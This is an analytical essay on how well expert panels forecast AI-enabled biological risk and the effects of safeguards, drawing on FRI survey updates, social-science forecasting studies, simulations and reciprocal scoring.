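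After the panel learned the 2025 results, FRI asked it to forecast a repeat of the trial. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77. The forecasters seem to have stayed very close to the result they had just seen. If bad advice from the models was a large part of the problem in 2025, these forecasts may be too low.

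### Stated and actual changes of mind

The same survey produced the median forecast of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Active Site also wanted to record in advance how different trial results would change these forecasts. About three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the actual results and answered again.

Of those 65 people, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median started lower, at 0.18%, and fell to 0.10%. Most of the panel had expected AI to help more than it did, so it was sensible to lower the forecasts.

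The size of the fall is harder to judge. For a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, the median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the participants succeeded and 1.3% if 50% did. On a straight line between those points, a 27% success rate corresponds to a risk of about 0.8%. A forecaster who expected 27% of participants to succeed, and whose forecasts followed this line, should have dropped from about 0.8% to about 0.3% on learning that only 5% had succeeded. The panel's median instead dropped from 0.3% to 0.2%.

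Each person's forecasts may still have been consistent, because the figures are medians from different questions, and the same result could mean something different from newer models than in 2025. A proper test would compare how far each person moved with how far they had said they would, but FRI reports only how many people moved in each direction.

In the second round, forecasters saw each other's answers as well as the trial results, and their forecasts ended up much closer together. A forecaster who moved from 1% to 0.3% may have been responding to the trial, to the rest of the panel, or to three months of other news. To isolate the effect of the trial results, FRI would have to show them to a random half of the panel before showing anyone the other forecasts.

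Other evidence suggests that people can be slow to respond to disappointing results. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Follow the science?* (2023) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which PhD students, academics and policy practitioners forecast the results of a field trial. Those randomly chosen to learn that a pilot had found no effect were as optimistic as the others, and self-described experts on the subject were especially resistant to the news. FRI's panel did respond on the narrower question, lowering its forecast success rate from 27% for 2025 to 7% for 2026. But it had seen the results of the full trial, which are harder to dismiss than those of a pilot.

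Even a perfect score on the updating test would show only that forecasters can predict how they will revise their own forecasts. Suppose one forecaster thinks a lack of laboratory skill is the main thing preventing attacks, and another thinks hardly anyone wants to attempt one. The first says a successful trial would triple their forecast, and the second says it would barely change theirs. After the trial, both could update exactly as they had said, though at most one of them is right about what the result implies for the risk of an epidemic. FRI's panel thought that if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the risk of an outbreak would roughly double. The trial tested how AI affects novices' success, but not whether the risk would double as a result.

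The same applies to safeguards. If a trial found that a new filter blocked 90% of dangerous requests, experts might lower their forecasts by exactly the amount they had said they would. But that amount would still depend on their judgement about how blocking requests affects epidemics.

### Other experiments with known results

One trial is weak evidence of how well forecasters predict, but social scientists have tested them on many more. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) used a deliberately simple experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. The researchers wrote 18 versions of the instructions, varying one paragraph to offer different motivations, such as payment or a comparison with other workers, and gave each version to about 550 people. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academic experts the results for three versions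 and asked them to predict the results for the other 15.

The experts' average forecast correlated well with the actual results (0.77). It was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts because their errors largely cancelled out. Even averaging five experts was a large improvement on asking one. This supports using panels, and it shows that people can predict causal effects when someone changes one thing at random and the setting is easy to understand.

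Expertise made less difference than the experts had expected. Full professors, highly cited researchers and people who had worked on the relevant topic were no more accurate than the other experts. As a group, the experts came closer to the actual scores than students or online workers did. But when DellaVigna and Pope compared only how the groups ranked the 15 versions, the non-experts did as well as the experts. The online workers' average ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the experts.

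People therefore seem to be better at judging which of several measures works best than at judging how well any of them works. This is more encouraging for someone choosing between safeguards than for someone who needs to know how much a safeguard reduces risk. The experts in this study had also seen three real results before they began, which helped them estimate the size of the effects. Respondents to a survey about epidemics have no comparable results to guide them.

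The rankings may be less reliable in other settings. In a trial published in 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes to encourage exercise on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would be most effective, possibly because many had similar effects and were therefore hard to rank. The six policies in FRI's nuclear survey may be hard to rank for the same reason, since the experts' median relative risks for them ranged only from 0.75 to 0.91.

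As in the laboratory trial, forecasters overestimated effects in the much larger collection of forecasts studied in *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), although the average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. The data covered all 100 projects posted on a forecasting platform for social scientists between 2020 and 2024, with 53,298 forecasts and results for 66 of the projects. Expertise in the field again didn't improve accuracy, and people who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate.

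If experts on biological risk share this tendency, their forecast of a 68% reduction is too high. If they overestimated the reduction by a factor of two, the safeguards would cut the risk by 34%, and the expected deaths averted would fall from 850 a year to 425. But no one knows whether two is the right factor, or whether the tendency applies to catastrophes. The social science trials measured outcomes such as test scores and donations over months or a few years. Many of the forecasters had also seen similar trials before, whereas no one has seen a trial of a screening law.

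These studies offer a way to find better respondents. DellaVigna and Pope found that people who predicted one version of the task accurately tended to do well on the others. They used this to select the best fifth of the students, who were 15% more accurate than the academic experts on the versions not used to select them. Predicting trial results tests whether someone can estimate effects, unlike the questions on which superforecasters earned their records. FRI could therefore ask its panels to predict the results of unpublished trials on biosecurity and AI, and see whether the people who do well expect safeguards to have larger or smaller effects than the rest do.

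Simulations, like trials, can provide answers to causal questions. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings), which used simulated worlds, including the strategy game *Civilization V*. Forecasters had to say how events would have turned out if something earlier had been different. The organisers of a simulation can rerun the world with that one thing changed, which nobody can do with real history. They can therefore score an estimate of P(Y|do(M)) directly, even for questions about wars and alliances.

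Such a simulation can test whether people can ignore misleading clues. An organiser could make the game's governments pass a protective law mainly when they were already in danger, then check whether forecasters still recognised the law's protective effect. But a player who learns how wars start in *Civilization V* has learned rules that its programmers wrote. Good scores would show that someone can reason about causes once they understand how a world works, but not whether experts understand the real world well enough to do the same, which is uncertain.

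### What a quiet year can show

Suppose governments adopt the safeguards from FRI's biological survey after AI has enabled many amateurs to make influenza virus, and a year passes without an epidemic. The median expert in that survey put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.4% with the safeguards, while a sceptic who thinks they achieve nothing would leave it at 1.25%.

The expert gave that outcome a probability of 99.6% and the sceptic gave it 98.75%. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one forecast over the other:

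0.996 ÷ 0.9875 = 1.009

A legislator who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the expert a 50.2% chance of being right. The expert would become twice as likely as the sceptic to be right after about 80 quiet years in a row, and 20 times as likely after about 350. But the expert's forecast implies a 75% chance of at least one epidemic over 350 years. A single epidemic would favour the sceptic by a factor of about three, cancelling out the evidence from more than 130 quiet years. The technology and the safeguards would also have changed long before then, so the two forecasts would no longer apply.

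Events that happen more often can settle disagreements much faster. Suppose one forecaster expects DNA companies to fill half of the dangerous test orders that inspectors send them after the screening law takes effect, and another expects a fifth. If the inspectors send ten orders and the companies fill two, that result is nearly seven times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. It would take about 225 years without an epidemic to provide as much evidence in the dispute between the expert and the sceptic. But the test orders provide evidence about how companies respond to the law, and don't show how many attackers would give up after a refusal.

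### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the nuclear survey used for distant questions, rewards people for predicting a group's median forecast instead of the truth. If the group is well informed and trying to be accurate, a forecaster's best guesses about its median and about the truth should be close. This gives people a reason to think hard about a question that nobody will ever settle.

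Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed the method in 2021 and tested it on questions whose answers could be checked. People paid for predicting other people's forecasts were about as accurate as people paid for predicting the truth. The researchers also had skilled forecasters use the method to estimate how many lives different Covid-19 policies would save, which is much closer to the question about safeguards. Nobody could check those estimates, so only the first study is evidence of accuracy.

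Whether the method works depends on whether people err in the same direction. In the key-pressing experiment, individual experts erred in different directions, and the average was better than nearly all of them. Someone paid to match that average would have had a good reason to give up their own odd views. In the laboratory trial, most people erred in the same direction. If FRI had paid its forecasters to match the panel's median for the AI group, an answer of 27% would have earned the top reward, so someone who knew that the true figure would be about 5% would have earned more by writing 27%.

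DellaVigna and Vivalt's results suggest that this second situation is common when people forecast the effects of interventions, because forecasters tend to make the same mistake of being too optimistic. The method can't correct a shared mistake, and it can't separate the three readings of a conditional forecast. If most panelists treat a screening law as a sign of competent government, or exaggerate its effect because they want it passed, a forecaster who knows this will earn more by doing the same.

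Publishing the results makes this problem worse, because anyone who has read that experts expect the safeguards to remove about two thirds of the risk knows roughly what the next panel of experts will say. They can score well by repeating the figure without thinking about viruses or DNA orders, and the agreement between the two panels would look like confirmation. An organiser could reduce copying by asking about new combinations of safeguards, for which no figure has been published. Scoring people against a group that had already predicted several trials well would also help, since its members have at least shown that they can estimate some effects. This would have helped only partly in the laboratory trial, because even the superforecasters' median for the AI group was three times the actual result.
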